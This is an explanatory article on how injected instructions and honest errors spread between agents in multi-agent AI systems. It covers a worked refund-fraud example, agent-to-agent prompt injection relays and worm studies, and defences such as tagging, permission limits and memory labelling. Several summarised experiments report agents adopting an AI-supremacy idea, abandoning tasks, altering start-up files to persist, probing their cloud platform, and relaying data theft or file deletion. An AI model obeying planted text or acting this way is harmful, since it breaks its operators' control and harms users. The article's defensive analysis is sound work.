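# Separating public and private channels in multi-agent AI systems to limit the spread of errors and injected instructions

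## What are public and private channels, and what can go wrong between agents?

A multi-agent AI system is a group of language models that divide a task, exchange messages and files, and act through software tools. In many such systems, some agents deal with outsiders, such as customers or people who write web pages, while others deal only with other agents. An error, or an instruction planted by an outsider, can enter through one agent and spread to the rest. Engineers try to limit this spread by separating the channels that connect agents to outsiders from those that connect agents to each other. How much this helps depends on whether it stops outsiders from reading what the agents write, from planting text in the agents' input, or both.

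### Agents and the text they work from

An agent is a language model that runs in a loop, calls tools and acts on the results. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 78 papers on attacks and defences, breaks the loop into six steps. The agent receives standing instructions from its developer and a request from its user. It may fetch background material from a database, and it may reason in writing about what to do next. It then produces a tool call, which names a tool and gives the values to pass to it. Ordinary software executes the call. The result goes back into the text that the model reads, and the loop starts again.

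Some tools only retrieve things, such as a web page or a customer's file. Others change things, for example by sending an email, overwriting a record or paying out money. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes retrieval tools from execution tools in this way, and also distinguishes planning a task from carrying out its steps. A simple agent both plans the task and carries out the steps. In larger systems, developers often give the planning to an orchestrator, an agent that splits the task and delegates the parts to sub-agents.

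The context is the text a model has before it when it produces its next output. It holds, in sequence, the developer's rules, the user's request, the web page the agent has just opened and whatever a sub-agent has reported. Wang and colleagues point out that this is unusual, because a conventional program takes different kinds of input through separate interfaces, whereas an agent takes all of them through one context, where only textual markers separate them. Developers usually trust the rules and the user's request, distrust tool results, and place database material somewhere in between, but all of it affects the same next output.

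A language model has no reliable way to tell which parts of its context are instructions and which are data. David C explains this problem in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published in December 2025. SQL is the standard language for querying databases. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a command into a field meant for data, such as the name field of a web form, and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this by fixing in advance which part of the query is the command, so that the database engine cannot run anything in the other part.

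No such cure exists for a language model, because the model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far. David C gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs. One candidate hides a line in his CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve him for interview, and the model may do so. This is called indirect prompt injection, in which an agent follows an instruction hidden in content it processes.

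Developers can train models to prioritize genuine instructions, and they can label outside text as data. These measures make attacks harder but don't create a boundary, because models judge who is speaking far more by how a text sounds than by the label around it, as Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*. David C thinks it quite possible that developers will never eliminate prompt injection the way they can eliminate SQL injection, and he advises designers to assume that some attacks will succeed.

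### Who can read, and who can write

A channel is any path by which content reaches or leaves an agent, including messages, tool calls and their results, shared memory, files and logs. A channel is public if outsiders can read it, write to it, or both. It is private if only the system's own agents and operators can do either.

| Channel | Can outsiders read it? | Can outsiders write to it? |
|---|---|---|
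| Reply to a customer | Yes | No, the agent composes it |
| Web page that an agent reads | Yes | Yes |
| Message between agents | No | Not directly, but an agent may quote or summarise outside text in it |
| Shared memory | No | Not directly, but an agent may store outside text there |
| Log | No, unless the operator shares it | Not directly, but it often records what outsiders sent |

A conversation with a customer is two channels, since the customer writes one half and reads the other. Opening a web page also sends information out, because the agent has to transmit an address to fetch the page, and whoever runs the server sees that address. If the agent built the address from private data, that data has left the system. Kim and colleagues describe such attacks, in which software automatically fetches a link containing confidential information.

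Outsiders who can read a channel threaten confidentiality, the property that information reaches only those allowed to read it. Engineers protect confidentiality by controlling what flows out of the private part of the system. Outsiders who can write to a channel threaten integrity, the property that only sources with authority over data and actions can influence them. Protecting integrity requires controlling what flows in. A system can have the first protection without the second. For example, a retailer may keep every internal note from customers but still let every customer's messages reach the agent that handles its money.

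Attackers often use one kind of access to gain the other. For example, someone who can only write to an agent may plant an instruction that makes it send out private files, so an integrity failure causes a confidentiality failure.

The channels in the last three rows of the table are all private, which limits who has access to them but doesn't establish where their content came from. Designers most easily go wrong with these channels, because they may be tempted to let agents trust whatever they find there. When an agent reads a web page and then reports to the orchestrator, it carries the page's content into a private channel, perhaps word for word. Some of the attacks that Wang and colleagues collected place instructions in an agent's memory or in log files, to be picked up there later.

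Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, write that such failures start when agents treat each other's messages as trusted reasoning by default. In a well-isolated system, they write, one agent's message remains a limited contribution that the others can weigh. Ordinary cooperation makes this hard to sustain, because agents forward messages, summarise them and store them in shared memory, and a summary seldom distinguishes what an agent established for itself from what an unknown source told it.

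Contamination occurs when one agent passes false data or unauthorised instructions to another, which then stores, repeats or acts on them. The term covers both attacks and accidents.

Model developers have set rules about which agents may instruct which. Under Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, an orchestrator acts as an operator or user for its sub-agents, so they should normally follow its instructions. The orchestrator should treat what the sub-agents send back as information, like a search result or a document. If that output contains instructions, the orchestrator should note them but does not have to follow them.

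Authority therefore runs only downwards, from orchestrator to sub-agent. Anthropic aims for this conduct, but a model that misjudges who is speaking may depart from it. The rule also doesn't stop a planted instruction that reaches the orchestrator. If the orchestrator repeats the instruction when it delegates, the sub-agent receives it from the party it is supposed to follow.

### A retailer's support system

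Consider a retailer that runs its customer support with four agents:

- The public reply agent reads customers' messages and writes the answers. It has no access to payments.
- The orders agent looks up purchases, addresses and deliveries in the order database.
- The refunds agent can pay money back.
- The orchestrator decides what each request needs and delegates the work.

All four can read and write a shared record for each customer. Customers can access only the conversation with the reply agent, so every other channel in the system is private.

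A customer whose kettle cost £40 writes that it arrived broken. A line further down in the message, phrased like an internal memo, says that head office has approved a £400 refund on this account and that staff should pay it without checking the order.

The reply agent cannot pay refunds, so nothing happens yet. It tells the orchestrator that the kettle is broken, that head office has approved £400 and that no check is needed. This summary repeats the message's content accurately but omits that the customer was the only source for the approval. The orchestrator reads it on a private channel, as a report from its own sub-agent.

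Even if the agent that receives the report follows Anthropic's rule and treats it purely as information, the agent has still been told that head office approved a refund, which is a good reason to pay one. It therefore instructs the refunds agent to pay £400. The refunds agent does so because a stranger's sentence has now reached it as an order from an agent with the authority to give one.

Security engineers would call this a confused deputy, meaning a component with high privileges that uses them on behalf of someone with low privileges. They can usually fix this fault in conventional software, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies because he sees no complete fix for them.

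This was a direct prompt injection against the reply agent, because the customer wrote straight into that agent's input. It was an indirect injection against the refunds agent, since the customer never had any contact with it.

The damage may outlast the conversation. If the reply agent has also entered the supposed approval in the shared record, any agent that opens the record next month will find it in the retailer's own files, with no memo-like phrasing to raise suspicion. Jing and colleagues note that a compromise is much harder to undo in a multi-agent system once shared memory is involved.

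An attacker can also use false data without any instruction. The same customer could state that she paid £400 for the kettle, which gives a filter no command to catch. If the refunds agent takes the price from the summary instead of the order database, it overpays by £360 while doing the task it was given. Kim and colleagues list this kind of attack separately, as malicious data injection, and one of their examples is an attacker who supplies the value for a sensitive financial parameter.

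Errors can also arise without an attacker. Suppose another customer asks why his lamp has not arrived. The orders agent swaps two digits of the order number, finds a different customer's parcel and reports that it was delivered on Tuesday. This report looks like any other. It comes over a private channel from the agent responsible for order information, and it contains no instruction.

The orchestrator accepts the mistaken claim that the lamp was delivered and has the reply agent tell the customer that he already has it. It also notes in the shared record that he claimed a refund for a delivered item. When he complains again, the refunds agent reads the note and turns him down. By then, two separate entries seem to confirm a delivery that never happened, but both come from the same mistake.

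An integrity failure can cause a leak here too. If the orders agent's report included the delivery address, the reply agent may pass it on as a helpful detail, and the lamp customer learns where a stranger lives.

Kim and colleagues observe that model mistakes do more harm in agents than in chatbots because agents act on them. They also show that attackers can exploit accidental mistakes. For example, models that write code sometimes call for software packages that do not exist, and attackers have registered malicious packages under the names models most often invent.

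### Three things an engineer can keep apart

Designers who talk about separating channels may mean separating audiences, separating permissions, or separating instructions from data. Each measure addresses a different part of the retailer's problem.

Separating audiences means controlling who can read what. The reply agent would receive only material that this customer may see, so a stranger's address would never enter its context and could not appear in an answer. This protects confidentiality but has no effect on the false memo, which travels in the other direction.

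Separating permissions means limiting what each agent can do. David C recommends that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. He takes this rule from an online exchange between the software developer Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under this rule, an agent that reads emails from strangers should have only the tools that the retailer would let a stranger use.

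Considered alone, the retailer's reply agent already satisfies this rule, but the £400 was still paid out because the customer's words reached agents with greater powers. The restriction would have to apply to every agent that receives the text. Taken literally, that would bar the refunds agent from acting on any complaint, since every complaint starts with a customer. A more workable version puts a fixed check outside the models. The payment software could look up the price itself and block any refund larger than what the customer paid, regardless of what any agent has sent it.

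David C favours safeguards like this, which do not depend on a model's judgment, over attempts to keep out all malicious text. In the example, the check cuts the loss from £400 to £40, and it would do the same if an agent had misread the amount. Limits on permissions mainly protect integrity, by capping the harm a contaminated agent can do. They also help protect confidentiality, because an agent cannot leak a file it cannot open.

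Separating instructions from data means preventing outside text from determining the system's actions. The reply agent might fill in a short form with an order number and a complaint type instead of writing a free-text summary. The form has no field for the memo from head office, so the refunds agent never receives it. This protects integrity against planted commands and is the only one of the three measures aimed at the weakness David C describes.

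It does much less against false data. A wrong order number fits the form as well as a right one, so the lamp customer will be refused again unless something in the system compares the number the orders agent looked up with the number the customer sent.

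## How do planted instructions spread from one agent to another?

The agents passed the false £400 approval to the retailer's refunds agent through ordinary summarising and delegating. Attackers can make this more reliable by adding an instruction to copy the text into messages to other agents. Each agent that obeys passes the attack to the next, so it can reach agents that never deal with outsiders.

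### How the relay works

Suppose one agent reads outside documents and the others see only internal messages. If the first agent opens a hostile document and follows an instruction planted there, it repeats the instruction in its output, either word for word or in a summary. Ordinary software delivers that output to a second agent. The second agent cannot open outside documents, so its designers may consider it protected, but it now has the instruction in its context as a message from another agent. If it also complies, its output carries the instruction one step further, even though the attacker has never written to a private channel.

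Lee and Tiwari (2024), in *Prompt Infection*, tested this relay on chains of agents running GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo, OpenAI models that are now several generations old. The first agent in each chain read an email, a PDF or a web page, and the later agents planned, summarised, edited and wrote. The planted text overrode the agent's original task, assigned jobs to agents according to their roles, carried a running note in which agents could store data, and included an instruction to reproduce the whole text.

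The running note let an attacker steal data that no single agent could have leaked. The web reader had no access to the database, the database agent could open customer records but could not send them out, and the coding agent could send data out but had none of its own. As the planted text passed through all three, the database agent added the records to the note and the coding agent wrote a program to send them to the attacker. Dividing permissions between agents therefore gave little protection once planted text could pass between them. The other attacks aimed to show the user a scam, a malicious link or false content. In those attacks, the last agent left out the copied text, so the user saw only an ordinary-looking answer.

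Lee and Tiwari compared these self-copying attacks with simpler ones that only told the first agent to pass on a command. When every agent could see the full message history, self-copying attacks generally did better, by about 14% with GPT-4o and 209% with GPT-3.5. The exception was data theft with more than three agents in the chain, where the simpler attacks did slightly better, probably because each agent in a self-copying attack could also make mistakes reproducing the long text.

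When each agent saw only part of the message history, self-copying attacks still spread, but they succeeded about 20% less often because the spread stopped if any one agent failed to copy the text. The simpler attacks rarely got past the second agent.

GPT-3.5 resisted self-copying attacks better overall than the more capable GPT-4o, largely because it made mistakes when carrying them out. Lee and Tiwari sorted the failed attacks by cause and found that 66% of those on GPT-4o failed because the model ignored the planted text, compared with only 9% for GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 more often garbled the copy or did nothing useful. Once GPT-4o accepted the attacker's steps, it carried them out accurately.

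They also tried a simple remedy called LLM tagging, which puts the sending agent's name in front of each message so that the recipient can tell another agent's output from a user's request. Tagging alone reduced attack success by only 5%. This fits the later finding by Ye and colleagues that models identify the source of a text more by how it sounds than by its label.

Tagging worked much better in combination with other defences. When it was combined with a standing instruction never to modify the user's request, 3% of attacks succeeded. When it was combined with a technique that repeats the user's request around each agent's message, 16% did. Combining tagging with marking, which inserts a special symbol to distinguish agents' text from the user's, stopped every attack in the test.

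That perfect score may not hold against other attacks. When Lee and Tiwari first tested marking alone, it also stopped every attack, but 76% got through after they wrote an attack that neutralised the symbol. They wrote all their attacks by hand, and they acknowledge that automatically generated ones can get past such defences.

### The arithmetic of spread

How far a planted instruction spreads depends on how likely each agent is to pass it on and how many other agents each one can reach. If a contaminated agent has k contacts and contaminates each with probability p, it contaminates pk others on average. The contamination grows from round to round if pk is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1.

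Suppose, using invented numbers, that p is 0.3 and each agent has five contacts. Then pk is 1.5, and one contaminated agent leads, on average, to between seven and eight new ones in the fifth round alone. With two contacts, pk is 0.6, and the expected number in the fifth round is below 0.1. An engineer can therefore contain the spread by making models harder to persuade, which lowers p, or by removing connections, which lowers k.

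The formula assumes that every contact is still clean, that p is the same for all of them, and that their outcomes are independent. None of these assumptions holds for long. For example, clean contacts ran out when Lee and Tiwari simulated small towns whose agents talked in random pairs. The planted text started with one agent and reached all ten agents in the smallest town after 4.7 turns on average, and all fifty in the largest after about eleven. Growth was roughly exponential at first and then slowed.

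Small details of the software can also change p a great deal. The town agents recalled only three memories at a time, and a model helped choose them by rating each memory's importance from 1 to 10. GPT-4o gave the planted text an average rating of 1.94, so agents soon stopped recalling it and the spread died out. The text spread throughout the towns only after Lee and Tiwari added a line aimed at the rating model, which raised the score to 10.

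Agents may not fail independently either, because many run on the same model and are likely to fall for the same text. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, lists such correlated failure among the reasons why a compromise of many agents could be unusually damaging. The formula also gives only an average. Even with five contacts and p = 0.3, there is a 17% chance that the first agent contaminates no others and the outbreak ends.

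In a chain, where each agent passes its work to exactly one other, the chance that a planted instruction reaches the end is the product of its chances at each hop. If every hop succeeds 90% of the time, 59% of attempts get through five hops. This assumes only one route, one try per hop for the attacker, and independent hops. A shared message history gives the instruction more routes, which helps explain why Lee and Tiwari's attacks did better when agents shared one.

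For a small system, the chain is usually more relevant than growth across a population. The retailer's refunds agent is two hops from the reply agent, so if each hop succeeds 90% of the time, an instruction planted in the reply agent reaches the refunds agent 81% of the time. Whether contamination would grow in a larger population hardly matters, because the attacker needs to reach only one agent that can pay out money.

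Larger systems contain different kinds of agents, and contamination can persist by moving back and forth between them. Suppose each contaminated agent, whether public-facing or internal, contaminates on average 0.5 others of its own kind and 0.8 of the other kind. Neither group could sustain the spread alone, but together they can because each agent contaminates 1.3 others in total. If the designers cut traffic between the groups enough to reduce the 0.8 to 0.2, the total falls to 0.7 and the spread dies out.

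Matsuoka does a more general version of this calculation, also with hypothetical values. His growth factor falls from 1.092 to 0.381 after operators isolate the system from outside and limit what can persist in storage. In theory, this is a strong argument for separating public-facing agents from internal ones, but it depends on whether that traffic can be reduced while the agents still do their work.

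### Ideas that agents adopt and pass on

*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) measured how readily newer models pass content on when other agents try to persuade them, both in a team of programmers and in a chain of strangers. It uses "mind virus" to mean an idea or goal that leads agents who adopt it to spread it to others.

The team had six agents working on a shared software project, with common files, direct messages and a memory file for each agent. One agent could only send messages, and its system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives from its developer or operator) was designed to make it convert the other agents to an idea. To find effective prompts, the researchers had a language model rewrite a pool of candidates over several generations and kept the versions that spread best. They counted an agent as contaminated only if its memory file clearly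 advocated the idea at the end.

A belief in AI supremacy over humans spread among agents running DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 rejected it. Harmless ideas spread more widely. A team of Claude Haiku 4.5 agents adopted whale welfare as a cause, wrote code for translating whale sounds and planned to contact researchers. In some AI-supremacy trials with Gemini, agents abandoned their tasks and altered start-up files so that the message would survive. In one of twenty trials, an agent probed the cloud platform it was running on.

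The spread fell sharply when the first agent could reach only one other agent, which then had to persuade the rest. The retailer's reply agent is similarly limited because it reports only to the orchestrator. However, the researchers had optimized these prompts in a team where every agent could talk to every other, so prompts optimized for the narrower arrangement might spread further.

The chain tested whether content could survive without continuous conversation. Two agents met, exchanged messages for ten turns each and then lost their context. Only their files survived. Each newly contaminated agent later woke up, read its files and met a clean agent, and so on down the chain. Here the researchers concentrated on payloads that called for a specific action:

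- leaving an advertisement for a cryptocurrency in a text file
- secretly altering the software that records changes to code
- running an installation script from an unknown source
- deleting files from a user's home directory

All four spread among both Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash agents. The success rate dropped slightly at the second hop and then stayed roughly constant. The payloads included an instruction to copy them exactly, which largely prevented the losses that occur when each agent retells a message in its own words. Beliefs were more fragile, and in several chains the contamination continued while its content faded. One message about American dominance ended up as a remark about the agents' operating system.

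The payload spread more often when an agent had saved it in the file describing the agent's character, which the software loaded into the system prompt at every start. These agents contaminated the next agent in 55% of meetings. The rate was 17% for agents that had saved the payload in another file, mostly because they overlooked or dismissed it when they started up. By the arithmetic above, a 55% success rate would sustain the spread if each contaminated agent met just two clean ones.

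The differences between models only partly carried over from one setting to the other. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused even when it found the payload in its own character file, and it warned the other agent instead. Gemini 3.1 Pro mostly resisted. GPT-5.4, which had rejected AI supremacy in the programming team, passed on the action payloads about as readily as Claude Haiku 4.5. A model's resistance to an offensive belief is therefore weak evidence that it will refuse a technical-sounding task. Papadopoulos and colleagues bred these payloads on Haiku and Gemini 3 Flash, so they were not optimised for the other models. A separate attempt to breed payloads against Sonnet also failed.

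Agents with no task or defined character were the easiest to contaminate, while agents with work to do often forgot to pass the message on. When the researchers told agents that they were on a social network, the agents became more suspicious and transmission dropped. Planted instructions may spread more easily through internal channels, because designers usually want agents to accept each other's messages without suspicion.

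A short warning had by far the strongest effect. The warning, a paragraph added to the agents' character file, described self-spreading ideas and told agents not to comply with any request to do something and pass it on to the next agent. None of the action payloads spread among agents with this warning. Some of those agents persuaded the contaminated agent to clean its own files.

A defence that works against existing attacks may fail once attackers know about it, as marking did. Papadopoulos and colleagues therefore evolved new payloads to get past the warning, using a model that could read full transcripts of failed attempts to rewrite them. Over 15 generations, none of the more than 150 payloads travelled beyond one hop. One version of the cryptocurrency payload, with subtler language about passing it on, made the first hop about 5% of the time.

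This result is encouraging, but the researchers tested the warning only on Claude Haiku 4.5 and with a fairly simple search. The same search had failed to find a working file-deletion payload against unwarned Haiku agents, but a different method, using the coding tool Claude Code, then found one. A more skilled attacker might likewise get around the warning, for instance with a jailbreak (text that causes a model to disregard its rules).

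The warning also targets requests to spread something, but contamination can spread without one. The retailer's customer never asked anyone to pass on her false approval. The reply agent passed it on because its job is to report what customers write, and a warning about self-spreading ideas gives it no reason to stop.

### Spread that waits in files and memory

Files and memories remain after a conversation ends, so instructions planted in them can take effect later. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (Zha and Wang, 2026) describes this delayed contamination as three events, written W ≺ R ≺ A, where ≺ means "comes before". In W, an agent writes text influenced by an attacker to a file or memory. In R, software puts that text back into a model's context. In A, the model takes a risky action, such as changing its settings or messaging other agents. Any amount of time can pass between these events.

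Many agents wake up on a schedule and read a file of outstanding tasks. If planted text gets into that file, the agent will read it at the next wake-up without further effort by the attacker. The agent may then post a message in a shared channel, another agent may save that message, and the cycle repeats. Zha and Wang conclude that reading can be more dangerous than writing in such systems, because stored text does harm only when a model reads it again.

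Zha and Wang searched the source code of three widely used agent frameworks and found 31 kinds of stored file that could carry planted text back into a model's context. They withhold the frameworks' names while the developers fix the problems. The text arrived as part of the user's request in 26 of these cases and in the system prompt in the other five. Models obeyed it more often when it was in the user's request, although Zha and Wang report this only as "high" and "lower", without figures. In a controlled test, text they had optimised to survive summarising and paraphrasing made three hops between agents on different frameworks.

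This is consistent with the chain experiment, even though the payload there spread best from the system prompt. The other files in that experiment had no effect unless the agent chose to open them, while the files that Zha and Wang studied could enter the context automatically. Both results suggest that designers should worry most about files that software loads automatically.

Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *AgentWorm*, attacked the configuration files in unmodified copies of OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent with more than 40,000 active installations. OpenClaw loads these files at the start of every session and gives them the same authority as the operator's instructions. A single message in a shared channel could make an agent write the planted text into its configuration. The agent then carried out the attacker's command at each restart and added the text to its replies, where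 other agents would read it.

The attacks delivered the text through web pages, direct messages and add-on packages that agents install from a public marketplace. Over 2,250 trials with five models, 63% of attacks succeeded. Attacks through add-on packages succeeded most often, at 82%, and no tested model reliably resisted them. The text travelled up to five hops, and the main obstacle was again models paraphrasing it. An adapted version worked about as well on a second framework, Hermes Agent, so the weakness is not limited to OpenClaw.

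The attack failed completely when Zhang and colleagues turned on OpenClaw's existing sandbox, which isolates the agent from the rest of the machine. However, in the publicly available configurations they examined, no deployment had enabled the controls that would stop the attack from spreading.

Zha and Wang propose a more general defence, RTW-A, which acts on each link of their sequence. It keeps a label on any stored text from an outside source and prevents that text from re-entering a model's context as trusted material. It also locks configuration files that do not need to change, and it allows only entries of fixed types into trusted memory, which excludes free-form summaries. After an agent reads outside material, RTW-A restricts the agent's riskier actions.

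Zha and Wang prove that attacker-controlled content cannot complete the sequence under these rules, and they report that RTW-A blocked all their demonstrated attacks while ordinary work continued. The proof requires the label to follow the text through every copy and summary, so the guarantee no longer applies if an agent retells a poisoned note without its label.

Contamination can spread between assistants that share no memory and never exchange messages. In *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), researchers at the University of Cambridge and other institutions simulated groups of people who each had a private assistant. The people exchanged ordinary documents and asked their assistants to read or write them. A poisoned report entered one assistant's memory. When its user later asked for a new document, the assistant included the planted text, and the next person's assistant read it.

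In the larger simulations with GPT-5.6 Luna, a 2026 model, the attack reached 60–80% of the assistants, through chains of up to eight hops. Private memory alone evidently did not isolate the assistants, since the attack passed between them through documents.

These figures come from an attack in which each contaminated assistant sent its new document to a service run by the attacker, which inserted a fresh copy of the planted text and sent the document back. Without this service, the text degraded at every hop, as in the other experiments. Blocking connections to unapproved addresses would cut the assistants off from the service. Protecting integrity therefore requires controlling what agents send out as well as what they take in.

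The spread of planted instructions is harder to notice when they take effect after a delay. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) describes attacks in which a document plants a false memory that stays dormant until a later conversation. Emergence AI observed something similar in a long simulation of eight virtual towns with ten agents each. Inc. Russia reports that seven towns each ran on a single model, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and that the eighth mixed several. The town running on Grok 4.3 collapsed on the fourth day, before the attackers reached it.

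Between days four and seven, the researchers sent the remaining towns three waves of hostile messages. The first came from an unknown sender and linked to a malicious page, the second appeared to come from another resident, and the third contained the instructions in the message itself. Agents in all seven towns recognised the danger and warned their neighbours, but some kept engaging with the material, and a few saved it in long-term memory as useful technical information. About 46 hours after the attack ended, one agent tried the link again. Techno-Science points out that someone checking straight after the attack could have concluded that the problem was over.

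On the tenth day, the researchers showed every agent a forged memo from the town's administrator, falsely describing a coming law that would shut down advanced AI systems. No town's agents collectively checked the memo before some of them acted on it. Agents in the DeepSeek town published a correction after 2 hours and 45 minutes, but the false version kept circulating. Agents in the Claude town took two days to refute it.

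These press accounts give no rate for the delayed access, so the 46-hour case shows only that such a relapse can happen. Emergence AI's researchers suggest separating agents' memories and tools more strictly and running longer security tests.

### What has happened outside the laboratory

All the successful relays described so far took place in simulations or controlled test systems. The best evidence from a live network comes from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Papadopoulos and colleagues searched its posts up to March 2026 for attempts at self-spreading. They removed one large spam campaign, then used keyword filters and a language model to narrow the remaining posts, about 700,000, to roughly 2,000 attempts by about 400 authors.

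Almost none of the attempts spread from agent to agent. In the most prominent case, seven accounts posted at matching intervals, which suggests that one person controlled them. A few other agents followed the instruction to repost, but activity ended soon after the seven stopped. In the terms used above, pk was well below 1. A mock religion called Crustafarianism lasted somewhat longer after its main promoter slowed down, though some of the later activity may have come from people who had heard of it elsewhere.

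The researchers also built a private copy of the network and tried to evolve payloads for it. No ordinary post spread contamination to a second agent. They had moderate success only when an installation script directly overwrote the agent's character file, as conventional malware would.

However, Moltbook is a poor guide to what happens inside companies. Its agents read many unrelated posts and tend to distrust strangers, while agents in a business receive assignments from known colleagues. The search also covered only explicit language about spreading, so it would have missed a false claim that agents repeated in good faith.

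Matsuoka searched a broader range of public evidence, up to 5 August 2026, for a complete compound attack, in which a dormant instruction reaches many agents, a later event activates it and the agents then cause widespread destruction. He found no public case that combined all these parts, although researchers have demonstrated them separately in laboratories and some have occurred in real incidents. His finding does not rule out smaller relays, which victims may not have noticed or disclosed.

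Attackers may not have needed relays so far. Papadopoulos and colleagues point out that anyone can flood a social network with automated posts, and that compromising one member of a typical team of coding agents already gives access to the shared machine. They expect relays to become more attractive as companies give sensitive permissions to specialised agents that outsiders cannot contact directly. For example, an attacker who wants to reach the retailer's refunds agent has to go through other agents.

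## How do honest errors spread between agents?

An honest error is false or misapplied information that nobody planted. The retailer's orders agent made one when it swapped two digits and reported a stranger's delivery. It could also make one by relying on an outdated delivery record or applying a note about one customer to another. Like planted instructions, these errors spread over private channels because agents normally act on what other agents report.

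### Why the recipient cannot see the sender's doubt

Suppose the orders agent found two parcels that might belong to the lamp customer and picked the more likely one. Its context holds both records and perhaps some written reasoning about the choice. But it reports only that the lamp arrived on Tuesday, and the orchestrator can't tell this report from one based on a single exact match.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes this loss as unavoidable when agents divide work. A single agent can look back at every step in one history, whereas a team has to compress that history into messages. The orders agent could write "probably", but the orchestrator may drop the word when it summarises the report for the next agent.

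Storage also hides doubt. An entry that was correct on Monday may be outdated by Friday, but agents can't tell unless its date stays attached. *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) uses the term "memory laundering" for cases where summarising transforms stored material that agents later reuse. Shared memory makes this worse because each agent trusts the store. According to *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, corrupt entries can therefore spread faster than safety checks on individual agents can contain them.

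### How errors compound

Suppose four agents work in sequence and each gets its step right 95% of the time. If their errors are independent and no later agent corrects them, the result is right only when all four steps are right, which has a probability of 0.95⁴, or about 81%. With ten agents, the probability falls to about 60%. For four agents to deliver a correct result 95% of the time, each would have to be right about 98.7% of the time.

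The same arithmetic applies when agents work in parallel on separate parts of a task and the result needs every part. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) proves that n such agents fail at most n times as often as one. In the example, four agents fail 18.5% of the time, 3.7 times as often as one.

A central agent that checks the others' work can reduce this. If it corrects a share d of the errors, each agent's effective error rate falls from p to p(1 − d). Correcting half the errors would raise the share of correct results from 81% to 90%, provided the checker introduces no errors of its own.

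Real errors are seldom independent, which helps in a chain. If all four agents tend to fail on the same difficult requests, their errors overlap and more than 81% of results are right. In the extreme case, they all fail on the same 5% of requests and 95% of results are right. Overlapping errors do more harm when designers rely on agents to check one another.

### When agreement is weak evidence

Suppose three agents answer the same question and the majority wins. If each is right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 99.3% of the time.

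Now suppose that all three look up the answer in the same record, which is wrong 5% of the time, and that each agent misreads it 2% of the time. One agent alone is right 93.1% of the time. Voting removes almost all the misreadings but only raises this to 94.9%. More voters cannot push it above 95%, because every agent that correctly reads a wrong record gives the same wrong answer. (This ignores the rare misreading that happens to hit on the truth.)

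The lamp customer's record has this flaw, so a third agent that reads its two matching entries and agrees adds no evidence. Two agents that check a claim only against each other don't add any either. To add evidence, an agent would have to check the fact independently, such as by searching the courier's system for the order number that the customer gave.

Kim, Gu and colleagues also found that teams whose agents produced very similar outputs succeeded slightly less often. The correlation was weak (−0.14) and doesn't show that similarity caused the failures, but it doesn't support treating agreement as a sign of quality.

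### An experiment with four agents in a row

Wang (2026), in *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems*, measured how far false content travels along a chain of four agents: a planner, an executor, a specialist and a validator. All four ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model that is now several generations old, but each had its own system prompt and context. Wang planted false content only at the planner, then ran the chain 100 times with no checks between agents and 100 times with each of two kinds of check at every boundary. A separate model judged whether each agent's output had adopted the false content.

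This was a deliberate injection, and the wider study planted preferences and instructions as well as false facts, so the results don't directly measure how honest mistakes spread. However, the later agents could receive the content only through the system's own messages, tool results and shared records, which is how an honest mistake would reach them.

| Condition | Final output contaminated | Agents contaminated, on average | All four contaminated |
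|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 75% | 2.34 of 4 | 39% |
| Comparison with trusted outputs | 0% | 0.74 of 4 | 0% |
| Adaptive anomaly detector | 4% | 0.72 of 4 | 0% |

Without checks, contamination rose from 40% of runs at the planner to 47% at the executor, 72% at the specialist and 75% at the validator. The validator was contaminated most often despite its title.

The totals also imply that the content often passed through the planner, the first agent, without visibly contaminating its output. The planner's output showed contamination in 40 runs, and in 39 of those all four agents were contaminated. But the final output was contaminated in 75 runs, so in at least 35 of them the planner's output had looked clean. An engineer who inspected only the planner's output would have missed nearly half of the contaminated final outputs.

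Checks at each boundary almost eliminated contamination of the final output, although at least one agent was still contaminated in 60% of runs. The check with the perfect score compared outputs with reference answers produced before the contamination. Wang treats its result as an upper bound because a working system usually has no such answers.

Wang tested a more realistic check on single agents running eight different models. A fresh call to the same model reviewed each answer without seeing the contaminated context. The check reduced contamination by between 20% and 79%, with a median reduction of 36.5%. On GPT-4o-mini, contamination fell from 50% to 25%.

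Asking a model to review its answer within the original context was much less reliable. It made no difference on GPT-4o-mini, and on Claude Sonnet 4 contamination rose from 70% to 80%. That rise is two runs out of twenty, so it may be chance, but the results give designers little reason to rely on this kind of self-check.

A fresh context helps most when the model can recognise the falsehood. In a test over a twenty-turn conversation, GPT-4o-mini never adopted planted claims that contradicted well-known facts, though two coding models did. All three models adopted planted preferences and kept them to the end. Wang suggests that a model can check a false fact against what it learned in training but has nothing to check a preference against. Much business data is like the preferences, since a model cannot use its training to check, for example, whether a lamp arrived on Tuesday.

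### Whether team structure contains errors

Kim, Gu and colleagues compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In independent teams, the agents worked alone and software joined their outputs without comparing them. In centralised teams, an orchestrator delegated the work and checked it. In decentralised teams, all the agents debated each other. Hybrid teams had an orchestrator and some direct messages between sub-agents. The researchers tested 260 combinations of structure, model and task, using nine models and six sets of tasks, including financial analysis, web browsing and programming.

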